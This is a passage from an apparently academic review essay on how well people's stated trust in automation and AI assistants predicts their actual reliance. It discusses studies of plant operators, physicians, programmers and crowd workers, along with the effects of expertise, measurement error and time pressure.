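Any sign of incompetence in the controller lowered operators' trust, even an error that made no difference to the plant's overall performance. This could make ratings change more than behaviour does, because an operator who notices a harmless error has learned something about the controller but has little reason to stop using it.

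In his 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee asked operators how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined these ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers.

Those percentages overstate how well a trust rating alone predicts behaviour. If an operator always runs the pump by hand, the individual bias is enough to predict that behaviour without a trust rating. Models of this type also use earlier values to predict later ones, so the percentages include the effect of habit.

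A replication suggests that habits can be very strong. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant and had 12 Japanese students run it with nine versions of the pump. Eight versions had faulty controls, a faulty display or both. The analysis excluded three students who let the plant crash. Average trust in the pumps ranged from 73 to 85 out of 100. Average time in automatic mode stayed between 60% and 68%, with a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points. That is close to the largest spread possible with such an average, so most students must have used automatic mode either nearly all the time or hardly at all.

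FORRT, a group that promotes open research, lists a 2021 replication of Muir and Moray as failed. That verdict concerns how trust develops with experience, so it doesn't settle whether trust predicts use.

### Which people rely more, and on which systems

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) gathers 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their reliance on automation. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, with a weighted mean of .15. A correlation of .15 means that differences in stated trust account for about 2% of the variance in reliance.

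The exact mean correlation isn't very meaningful, because about half of its weight comes from one paper and several of the correlations seem to come from the same participants. Chance alone doesn't explain the wide range, which includes a correlation of .44 among 120 people and one of −.22 among 98. Trust and reliance probably rise together in some settings but not in others.

The highest correlation, .71, comes from Muir and Moray's second experiment. Patton's table lists six operators for that correlation and six for another from the same paper, which was −.16. With six people, a correlation of .71 is compatible with a true value from about −.24 to .97. The table also includes three negative correlations, between −.17 and −.23, from a 1992 paper by Lee and Moray.

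Lee and Moray's research produced both a model that predicted use well and negative correlations between trust and use. These findings are compatible because the model followed operators over time, whereas Patton's correlations compare one person with another. Suppose Rosa, who is bad at manual control, rates her trust in a controller at 4 out of 10 but uses it 70% of the time. Ivan, an expert, rates his trust at 7 but uses it 30% of the time. An engineer then improves the controller, and both raise their ratings by two points and their use by 15 percentage points. Trust and use have risen together for each person, but Ivan still trusts the controller more than Rosa does and uses it less.

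Patton's own experiments support this role for self-confidence. In a simulated warehouse, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. The same pattern appeared in a task where participants had to detect hostile ships.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also covers experiments that varied system accuracy. Higher accuracy increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased reliance. The exact ratio depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with percentages of use, but both measures moved in the same direction. Ratings may therefore be a fairly good guide to which of two systems people will rely on more, even though they are a poor guide to which of two people will rely more on a given system.

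Trust ratings can fail to predict whether people rely on a system. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and others in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that neither people's results on proxy tasks nor their stated trust and preferences predicted how well they made actual decisions with the AI's help. Proxy tasks are artificial exercises, such as predicting an AI's answer from its explanation, that stand in for real decisions. People could have relied more on the explanations they preferred and made worse decisions as a result, so this finding about performance doesn't show that they ignored those explanations.

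### An assistant that was always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings and reliance in four preregistered experiments with chatbots. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five questions with an advisor and answered those again.

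The advisor was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. Depending on the group, it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's initial answer. Afterwards, participants rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

The third experiment is missing from this table because Jones and colleagues describe its ratings without giving the averages:

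| Experiment and advisor | Record on first four questions | Would follow its advice (1 to 7) | Adopted its answer on the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, with feedback | Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| 1: AI, with feedback | Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| 1: AI, with feedback | Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |
| 2: AI, no feedback | Always right | 4.5 | 90% |
| 2: AI, no feedback | Right half the time | 3.9 | 88% |
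| 2: AI, no feedback | Always wrong | 3.9 | 89% |
| 4: AI, with feedback | Always right | 5.4 | 90% |
| 4: AI, with feedback | Right half the time | 4.0 | 55% |
| 4: Human, with feedback | Always right | 4.3 | 51% |
| 4: Human, with feedback | Right half the time | 3.8 | 45% |

When participants received feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the advisor's record affected both their ratings of the AI and their reliance on it. Without feedback, the record had no clear effect on either. Jones and colleagues conclude that self-reports mostly tracked reliance.

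They stress one exception, the assistant that was always wrong. In the first experiment, feedback had shown participants that all four of its answers were wrong. Participants rated it 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its next answer.

The choice of the fifth question helps explain this. In the first two experiments, it was the question a participant had been least sure about, either among their correct answers or among their incorrect ones. In the first experiment, their average confidence in that answer was about 21%. Jones and colleagues calculate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance, so the 61% switch rate was about 21 percentage points above chance. The assistant was also right about the fifth question for roughly half of the participants. Someone with almost no idea of the answer could distrust the assistant in general and still find this argument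 convincing.

The percentages in the paper's abstract for helpful and unhelpful assistants come from the third experiment, which used a much harder test. The fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and on that question the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of participants adopted the wrong answer if the assistant had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

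The table also shows that a trust rating alone is a poor guide to how often people will follow an advisor. Groups with average ratings between 3.8 and 4.3 out of 7 adopted the advisor's answer from 45% to 95% of the time. Some of this variation comes from the questions, since participants in the fourth experiment were usually confident in their first answers. They also had different advisors.

In some ways the ratings were more sensitive than behaviour to how good the assistant was. Even without feedback in the second experiment, participants noticed that the always-right assistant made fewer errors. They rated how often it was wrong at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for each of the other two assistants. But they followed all three about equally often on the fifth question.

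Participants may have suspected the worse assistants, but not strongly enough to act on it. Or their behaviour may have shaped their suspicions. They had resisted more of the false arguments on the first four questions, so they may have remembered disagreeing with an assistant and concluded that it was often wrong.

All these comparisons are between group averages, so they don't show whether the people who gave the lowest ratings were also the ones who resisted the assistant's advice.

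### Why ratings and actions come apart

A person's trust rating should predict how often they rely on a system better than it predicts whether they accept any one answer. The rating reflects a general attitude, but each decision also depends on many things besides trust, including how plausible the answer looks and whether the person happens to know the subject. Over many decisions, these other influences partly cancel out.

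This helps explain the 61% figure, which comes from one decision per person. It explains Patton's average less well, because Patton defines dependence as how often a person uses automation. A rating of the particular answer might predict behaviour better than a rating of the system. Each person in Park and colleagues' experiment judged a single item, and their trust, agreement and error detection were related, though perhaps partly because they wanted to be consistent.

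In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US military aviators performed four tasks at once in a simulator, with automation available for each. They completed the Jian trust questionnaire and another about their general readiness to trust technology. Neither score predicted how they used the automation. The aviators were more likely to accept automation when prompted if their workload was high, and more likely to turn it on without a prompt for some tasks than for others.

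The study had only 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate link with trust. Patton's review also reports mixed results on workload. In one study, reliance and trust both stayed the same when the task became more demanding. In another, trust and compliance with the automation's alerts both rose, but people were less willing to rely on it when it gave no alert.

Jones and colleagues have better evidence that people follow advice they distrust when they have no good alternative. In all four experiments, participants were harder to persuade when they started out more confident. After feedback showing that the assistant was always wrong, they adopted its answer 61% of the time on questions they were unsure about, but only 21% of the time on questions they had answered correctly with great confidence. The two figures come from different experiments, and the assistant was always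 wrong on the fifth question only in the later one, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, the pattern matches the hypothetical example of office workers who submitted answers they had marked as wrong because they couldn't supply better ones.

A correlation can also be low because people hardly differ on one of the two measures, which is called *restricted range*. If trust and reliance have a correlation of .5 among all users, but the volunteers for a study have only half the usual spread in trust, the correlation among the volunteers will be about .28. The range of behaviour can also be restricted. About 90% of participants in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues followed the assistant, so even a perfect questionnaire would have had few differences to predict. Restricted range may partly explain why ratings and reliance rise and fall together more clearly when researchers vary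 system accuracy, since large differences between systems widen the range of both.

Finally, the measures themselves contain random error, which lowers the correlation between them. Statisticians call this *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour)

"Reliability" here means measurement reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust questionnaires often score about .9. If the behavioural measure scores only .3, perhaps because each person makes just a few decisions, an observed correlation of .15 implies a true correlation of .15/√(.9 × .3), or about .29. Trust would then account for about 8% of the variance in reliance instead of 2%.

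The figure of .3 is only an illustration. For the true correlation to be .5, the reliability of the behavioural measure would have to be as low as .1, and the experiment would then barely measure how much any individual relies on the system. Behaviour seems to be much more consistent than that in some tasks, such as the replication of the milk plant, where students tended to leave the pump in one mode. Correcting for attenuation also can't make a negative correlation positive, so the −.22 in Patton's table would only become more negative.

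The formula also assumes that each measure captures the intended quantity with only random error. Different trust questionnaires may not measure the same attitude. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that two trust scales measured distinct constructs. An average over studies with different questionnaires therefore mixes several relationships between trust and behaviour, and correcting for random error cannot separate them.

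Noise probably makes the link between trust and reliance look weaker than it is, but it is unlikely to hide a strong link. There is more direct evidence for two other explanations of the weak link, self-confidence and the lack of an alternative. Both concern what people think of their own abilities, which a questionnaire about the system doesn't measure.

### Watching where people look

If reliance is a poor measure of trust, how often people monitor a machine might be a better one. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and John Lee found the same pattern. Eye trackers can record monitoring without interrupting people's work.

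Patton reports an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is limited, since the average comes from three correlations in two studies with 41 people in total. It also excludes a third study, in which participants could reveal extra information before deciding whether to accept the automation's advice. In that study, participants with higher trust in the automation looked up more information, with a correlation of .35. Including this study weakens the average correlation to −.14.

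Patton excluded the study because revealing and interpreting information takes more effort than glancing at a display. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the −.31 harder to apply to AI explanations. Opening a chatbot's sources or reading its reasoning trace also takes effort, so the excluded study may be the closest match to these uses.

Monitoring also seems to reflect only part of trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pooled three experiments and distinguished trust in the automation's performance from trust in its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). People looked at the automation less when they had more trust in its performance, but the other two kinds of trust had no such relationship with looking. Explanations are often meant to show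 people how a system works, so an eye tracker could miss the change in trust that an explanation produces.

Workload can also make eye movements misleading. Patton describes an experiment in which people looked at an automated task less as their workload increased, although their trust in the automation fell. A researcher with only the eye-tracking data would probably have concluded that trust had risen. With written explanations, long reading times are ambiguous too, because someone who spends two minutes on a paragraph may be suspicious of it, interested in it or confused by it.

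### Whether to keep asking for ratings

One argument for dropping ratings is that researchers can easily give people wrong answers from an AI and observe whether they accept them, which makes a questionnaire an inferior substitute. Considerable evidence supports dropping them. Ratings explain little of the difference in reliance between people, and similar ratings can accompany very different rates of following advice. Buçinca and colleagues also found that ratings didn't predict performance. An earlier review led by Ranes judged behavioural measures the best and most suitable for studying trust among military aircrew.

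But behaviour in an experiment can also be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. A company that had tested the always-wrong assistant only on questions people were unsure about would have badly overestimated how often they would follow it on questions they felt sure of. Nor is reliance a measure of trust, because users with no other source of help may follow a system they think is bad. A company that took their high rate of use as a sign of trust might not find out that anything was wrong until a competitor appeared.

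Patton gives a reason to keep ratings even if they don't predict reliance. Two operators may use the same automation equally often, but the one who distrusts it is likely to feel more stress and spend more time checking it, which can hurt performance on other tasks. A rating could reveal this difference when a record of their decisions would not. Ratings can also respond to changes in a system's quality before behaviour does, as in the studies by Patton and Wickens and by Jones and colleagues.

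Researchers who keep ratings for these reasons should name them carefully. A rating that rises with system accuracy might only measure how accurate people think the system is, as the skin-lesion ratings suggested. "Perceived accuracy" would then be a more precise name than "trust", and readers would be less likely to assume that people will act on their ratings.

Scharowski and colleagues suggest measuring both trust and reliance. The main advantage is that the combination can help researchers find a remedy when people's ratings and behaviour don't match, a mismatch that neither measure can show alone. People who rate a system poorly but follow it anyway may need another source of advice or an easier way to check its answers. Those who rate it highly but ignore it may already be good at the task, or they may find the system too much trouble to use.

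Measuring both stated trust and behaviour has drawbacks. Asking people about trust before a decision can make them more cautious, while asking afterwards may lead them to give a rating that justifies what they just did. An experiment with two main outcomes is also more likely to find an effect by chance, unless the researchers say in advance which outcome their conclusion depends on. Researchers can manage these problems, for example by asking only some participants for ratings, and the results so far support taking both measures whenever a study makes claims about both.

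It would help to record people's confidence in their own answers before they see the AI's, because self-confidence strongly affects reliance. Researchers could also report the correlation between trust and reliance across people separately from the correlation within each person over time. Many don't publish even summary statistics, so Patton had to leave numerous papers out of the review.

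## Who the raters are: lay people, students and experts

Self-confidence affects reliance partly because confident people often have an answer of their own. Suppose three people read a chatbot's solution to a physics problem. A physics teacher works out the answer, compares it with the chatbot's and may never look at the explanation. Someone who gave up physics at 14 can't do this and has to judge the answer by whether the explanation sounds careful and uses the right vocabulary. A student halfway through the course may follow the algebra for three lines and trust the rest. If all three mark the answer correct, the experimenter records identical verdicts, even though the teacher's mostly measures knowledge of physics and the second reader's mostly measures how persuasive the explanation was.

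Raters who judge an AI's answers only by their own can make any explanation look useless. Suppose a teacher gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and accepts the AI's answer only when it matches their own. Each verdict on the AI is then right exactly when the teacher's own answer is right, so the teacher will judge 80% of the AI's answers correctly whether the explanations are good, bad or missing. This is why Palod and colleagues recruited people who probably couldn't solve most of the exam problems.

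### Knowing the subject and knowing the machine

"Expertise" can mean three things in these experiments, and a person can easily have one without the others. *Domain expertise* is knowledge of the subject, such as how to read a chest X-ray. *Knowledge of AI* is understanding how AI systems work and fail. *Item familiarity* is knowing the answer to a particular question.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw an ordinary AI model's predictions, and by 4.4 points when they also saw a heatmap of the X-ray. A deliberately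 biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with a heatmap.

The heatmaps should have shown clinicians that the models were biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's account of the experiment for the University of Michigan, describes one model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and heatmaps that pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians know that low bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but to make use of the heatmap they also had to realize that a highlight on bone meant the model was using age as a shortcut. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, commented that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

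Lack of knowledge about AI is a plausible reason for the result, but some clinicians may have ignored the heatmaps. The estimated benefit of the heatmaps, 2.3 points, is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse.

### Familiarity with a single problem

Palod and colleagues measured item familiarity directly. Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows how often their verdicts on the AI's answer were right:

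| What participants saw | "I know it" | "I might solve it" | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Without an explanation, people who said they knew the answer did well, and everyone else did slightly worse than chance. Every kind of explanation was associated with better verdicts, but only among people who didn't know the answer. An average over all participants mixes these two patterns.

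The one-sided explanation helped least when people couldn't solve the problem. More than half of the answers they accepted after reading it (53.6%) were wrong, about the same as with no explanation (54.3%). With the raw trace, 43.9% were wrong. People who can't check an answer may still learn something from how an explanation is written, perhaps because a raw trace includes some hesitant wording that a one-sided explanation leaves out.

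The gap between 80.0% and 46.7% should be interpreted with a lot of caution, because familiarity alone may not account for it. Palod and colleagues could randomize the explanations but not familiarity. The problems that people recognized were probably easier, and the people who recognized many of them were probably better at science. Also, only people who claimed to know an answer had to write it down before they saw the AI's, and committing to an answer could itself have made them more critical.

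Comparisons within a column are fairer, because participants rated their familiarity before they saw any explanation. But some of the groups may be very small. The 61.5% and 76.9% in the "I know it" column would result from 8 and 10 correct verdicts out of 13. Palod and colleagues suggest that summaries suit people who know the problem and two-sided explanations suit people who are unsure. That is reasonable, but the ranking in the first column could have changed if two or three verdicts had been different.

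### Physicians who receive bad advice

Studies that compare professions use larger samples. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in them. Each participant saw eight chest X-ray cases with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

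| Result | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| How much lower they rated inaccurate advice (regression estimate) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Wrong diagnosis in both cases with inaccurate advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right diagnosis in both cases with inaccurate advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists were better at recognizing bad advice, but it still harmed their diagnoses. They did 40.1% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 37.5% better. Every case came with advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes the physicians would have made without it. Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they were wrong on both X-rays that came with inaccurate advice, but some of them may just have found those X-rays hard.

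Radiologists also rated the quality of advice an estimated 0.53 points lower when it had an AI label. The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, which was not statistically significant, and Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the experts showed an aversion to AI. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because with standard errors of about 0.15 the two estimates could easily differ this much by chance. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, however, so a hospital that asked its radiologists what they thought of AI advice would have underestimated how much the advice influenced them.

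A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, cites two studies in which experts were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice and one in which self-confident people were less likely to follow it. This fits the results for radiologists. Expertise gives some protection, but a quarter of the specialists in a field can still be wrong every time the AI's advice is wrong.

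The same type of physician may respond differently to an explanation. The title of a 2023 follow-up states its main result: *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Because this benefit came from correct advice, greater compliance alone could explain it.

### Radiologists and a model's reasoning

Those experiments used short advice or heatmaps, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written reasoning. In this study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that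 led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were more accurate than those without AI by 12.2 percentage points, than those given a single diagnosis by 7.2 points, and than those given a list of diagnoses by 9.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues think they did better because the reasoning helped them find and correct GPT-4's mistakes.

Their data on how often radiologists followed GPT-4 only partly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, 30.4% of the reasoning group's answers matched it. In the group shown a single diagnosis, 25.0% or 30.6% did, depending on whether the accompanying text was right. So the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses any more than a single diagnosis did. Radiologists who saw the list did worse than both groups, giving GPT-4's wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time.

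The reasoning group also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The advantage of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help made more of a difference.

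Even on cases from their own subspecialties, radiologists given the reasoning scored 13.0 points higher than those without AI, about the same as the gain in the whole sample. These specialists had more reason than the physics teacher to use the explanation, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, and so even specialists met cases they couldn't have solved alone. Whether someone counts as an expert in an experiment therefore depends on the system as well as on their qualifications. As systems improve, professionals will more often have to judge answers that they couldn't have produced.

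*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) uses interviews to show how radiologists try to check an AI's estimate of how far a cancer has spread. When an explanation pointed to individual lesions, radiologists became more confident in the AI if the lesions matched what they saw on the scan, and less confident if the explanation exposed a mistake. They could check the lesions this way, but not how the AI used them to determine the cancer stage. They most trusted an explanation that resembled clinical reasoning, which suggests that experts can also be swayed by an explanation's style.

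### Programmers and code review

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) studied code review, where AI explanations are already common. They recruited 34 people with programming experience through the research recruitment site Prolific. Each person accepted or rejected nine changes to Python programs, with a recommendation from GPT-4o for each change. For three changes they saw only the recommendation, for three they also saw the reasons for it, and for the other three they saw the recommendation, the reasons and detailed comments on particular pieces of code.

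| What participants saw | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed comments | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Trust was highest with the most detailed explanation, but agreement was highest with the shorter one. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail makes a system seem more credible but also gives programmers more to object to. When explaining their decisions in writing, participants expressed doubt about the AI's argument only with the version that had detailed comments.

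The experiment can't show whether the detailed comments would have helped people catch bad recommendations, because it didn't include any. The AI's recommendation always matched what the project had actually done with the change. By that standard, everyone who disagreed with the AI was wrong, and the detailed comments led some people away from right answers. The standard is imperfect, though, since two competent programmers can disagree about whether a change is worth making.

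The difference between the two kinds of explanation is also uncertain. It was not statistically significant for trust or agreement once Gao and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. They found a flaw in the program that assigned code changes to the three versions, which paired some changes and versions more often than others, so some of the difference may come from easier code.

The paper's conclusions are about software developers, but only 16 of the 34 participants listed a developer job as their role. The rest were students or chose "Other", and participants rated their own Python skills at 3.18 out of 5 on average. Gao and colleagues looked for differences by role, programming experience and experience with AI, and found no consistent pattern. They rightly decline to treat this as evidence that experience makes no difference. A comparison of 16 people with 18 has a good chance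 of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or more, which is larger than most effects in this field.

### First impressions

Expertise can also determine whether the order of an AI's mistakes matters. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 116 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI and a highlight on the features that justified it. Some participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the others knew little or nothing about it. The labels were right for 19 photographs and wrong for 21. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust after every five photographs.

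Experienced participants who saw the wrong labels first had lower average trust than any other group. Experienced participants who saw the right labels first changed their ratings the most as mistakes appeared. Novices' trust stayed high in either order, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to novices being unable to see the mistakes. A single rating at the end would have depended heavily on the order for experienced participants.

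Nourani and colleagues attribute the experts' early distrust to a negative first impression. But the AI was wrong more than half the time and didn't deserve much trust, so the experts with the worst first impression may have ended up with the most accurate opinion of its overall record. They were too harsh only if the 19 correct labels at the end predicted the next label better than all 40 did. Real systems rarely make all their mistakes in one block, and order would probably matter less if the errors were more spread out.

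The two groups differed in more than their knowledge of insects. Most of the novices were computing students, who may have had their own ideas about image classifiers, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of knowing little entomology from that of knowing more about AI.

### The same questionnaire in different hands

Nourani and colleagues compared experts' trust ratings with novices', but the two groups may have used the scale differently. One of the seven statements that Gao and colleagues took from the Hoffman trust scale is that the system can perform the task better than a novice human user. A programmer with 20 years' experience might think of an intern and agree, while still checking every line the system writes. A beginner who agrees is saying that the system is better than they are. They might both answer 4 out of 5, even though the beginner has given the system much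 more authority.

Tests of measurement invariance could show how serious this problem is. The validation studies described earlier compared trust in different systems, or answers from men and women, but did not compare professionals with laypeople. An invariance test usually requires a few hundred people in each group, and it is hard to recruit that many radiologists. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to compare radiologists who see explanations with radiologists who don't than to compare radiologists' scores with the public's.

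Researchers also vary in how they ask professionals about trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging, four of which found higher stated trust with explanations. In one study it describes, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. The pathologists had to estimate a change in their own attitude, and many physicians would find it natural to say that an explanation had helped. Comparing trust between physicians who had and hadn't seen explanations would give better evidence.

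### Choosing whom to recruit

Researchers often use crowd workers because professionals are scarce and busy. Gaube and colleagues emailed staff and trainees at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and limited the experiment to eight cases so that enough of them would finish it. As a result, each physician saw only two pieces of bad advice, and the sample leaned towards less experienced physicians. Spitzer and colleagues recruited from a market research firm's panel of medical professionals. Of the 156 people who agreed to participate, 42 didn't finish and 13 more failed an attention check or were duplicates. The remaining 101 radiologists were an unusually large sample for this kind of study, but each of the four groups had between 23 and 30.

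Students are a common compromise between lay people and experts. The 144 "clinicians" invited to take part in *How Clinicians Perceive Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Technologies in Diagnostic Decision Making* (2021) were students training to be family nurse practitioners. Such students usually have nursing experience, so the label is defensible. But they had used the diagnostic AI in a simulation lab, and a reader of the title would probably picture people who diagnose patients for a living. Students are a better choice when the question is about learners, or about people who can follow an argument but couldn't have produced it.

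Crowd workers can stand in for professionals in some respects. If radiologists can solve 70% of their cases alone, a researcher can give crowd workers puzzles that they solve 70% of the time, to study how people use explanations when they can check most answers but not all. This reproduces the professionals' success rate but not their training in what to look for, their working habits or their responsibility for a patient. The method would be sensible for narrowing ten explanation designs to two before testing those on radiologists, but it would give a poor estimate of how many wrong diagnoses radiologists will accept.

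For many questions, though, laypeople are the right sample. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement are not dermatologists or lawyers, and an experiment with dermatologists would show little about how laypeople decide what to believe. Laypeople are also affected by AI that only professionals operate. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan university courses with a simulated human adviser, who in some versions used an AI to check the plan. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though every final plan was valid. They didn't trust the AI more for correcting the mistake. Advisers could not have replaced the participants, because the study was about trust among people who can't check the advice themselves.

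In any group, a job title is only a rough guide to whether someone can check a particular answer. Researchers can test this more directly by having participants, or a separate group from the same population, attempt the problems without AI. The results would show which judgments probably came from people who knew the answer and which came from people who relied only on the explanation.

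## Time limits and the effort of checking

Someone who can find the mistake in an AI's answer still needs time to look for it. People usually make more mistakes when they work faster, which psychologists call the *speed–accuracy trade-off*. If an AI has already supplied an answer, a hurried person can also just accept it. Suppose a pharmacist believes a program gets 95% of doses right. She checks every dose on a quiet morning but accepts most unchecked when there is a queue. She relies on the program more when she is busy, but she would probably give it the same trust rating both times, because her opinion of it hasn't changed.

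*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology experiment, found that participants' agreement with the AI's advice rose under time pressure from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their average confidence in their own estimates hardly changed (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5). The rise in agreement was small, though, and the confidence ratings didn't measure trust in the AI.

### Deadlines, pay and length

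An experimenter can impose a deadline, but people also hurry without one. A crowd worker who earns a fixed fee per answer doubles their hourly income by halving the time spent on each. People may also skip checking because the text is too long. Few would read 20 pages of reasoning to check which of two phone plans is cheaper, even if they had time and gained nothing by finishing early.

Researchers should distinguish these cases because they have different remedies. Lifting a deadline doesn't help the crowd worker, and hourly pay doesn't help when 20 pages aren't worth the time to read. Length also complicates experiments that compare an explanation with a bare answer under the same deadline. If people have two minutes and the explanation takes 90 seconds to read, that leaves 30 seconds to work on the problem themselves. The explanation could then increase reliance just by using up their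 time.

### Treating aliens against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on imposed time pressure. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI's average score was 0.70.

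Some participants saw the advice along with the puzzle, and others only after giving a first answer. A third group got a random mixture of the two, with no advice on some puzzles, and a fourth never got advice. Swaroop and colleagues created time pressure with a clock for the whole shift and a timer showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds for each puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the timer turned red and counted into negative numbers, but people could carry on.

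In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the timers. Among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, over-reliance (giving the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or inferior) rose only from 51% to 56%, which was not statistically significant. The design probably hid part of the effect, because people who started without timers sped up when the timers appeared and kept working fast after the timers were gone.

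The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either with timers or without. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for people without timers and the second for people with them:

| When people saw the AI's advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
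| After a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

With timers, over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, but their average score fell by only 0.03, partly because accepting an inferior medicine counted as over-reliance but still earned half a point. They also worked almost twice as fast. At these average speeds, a person would complete about 29 puzzles in a 20-minute shift with timers and 16 without, earning roughly 22 points instead of 12. Relying more on the AI was a sensible response to the time limit if the aim is to treat as many aliens as possible, but it would be a bad one if a single wrong medicine were fatal.

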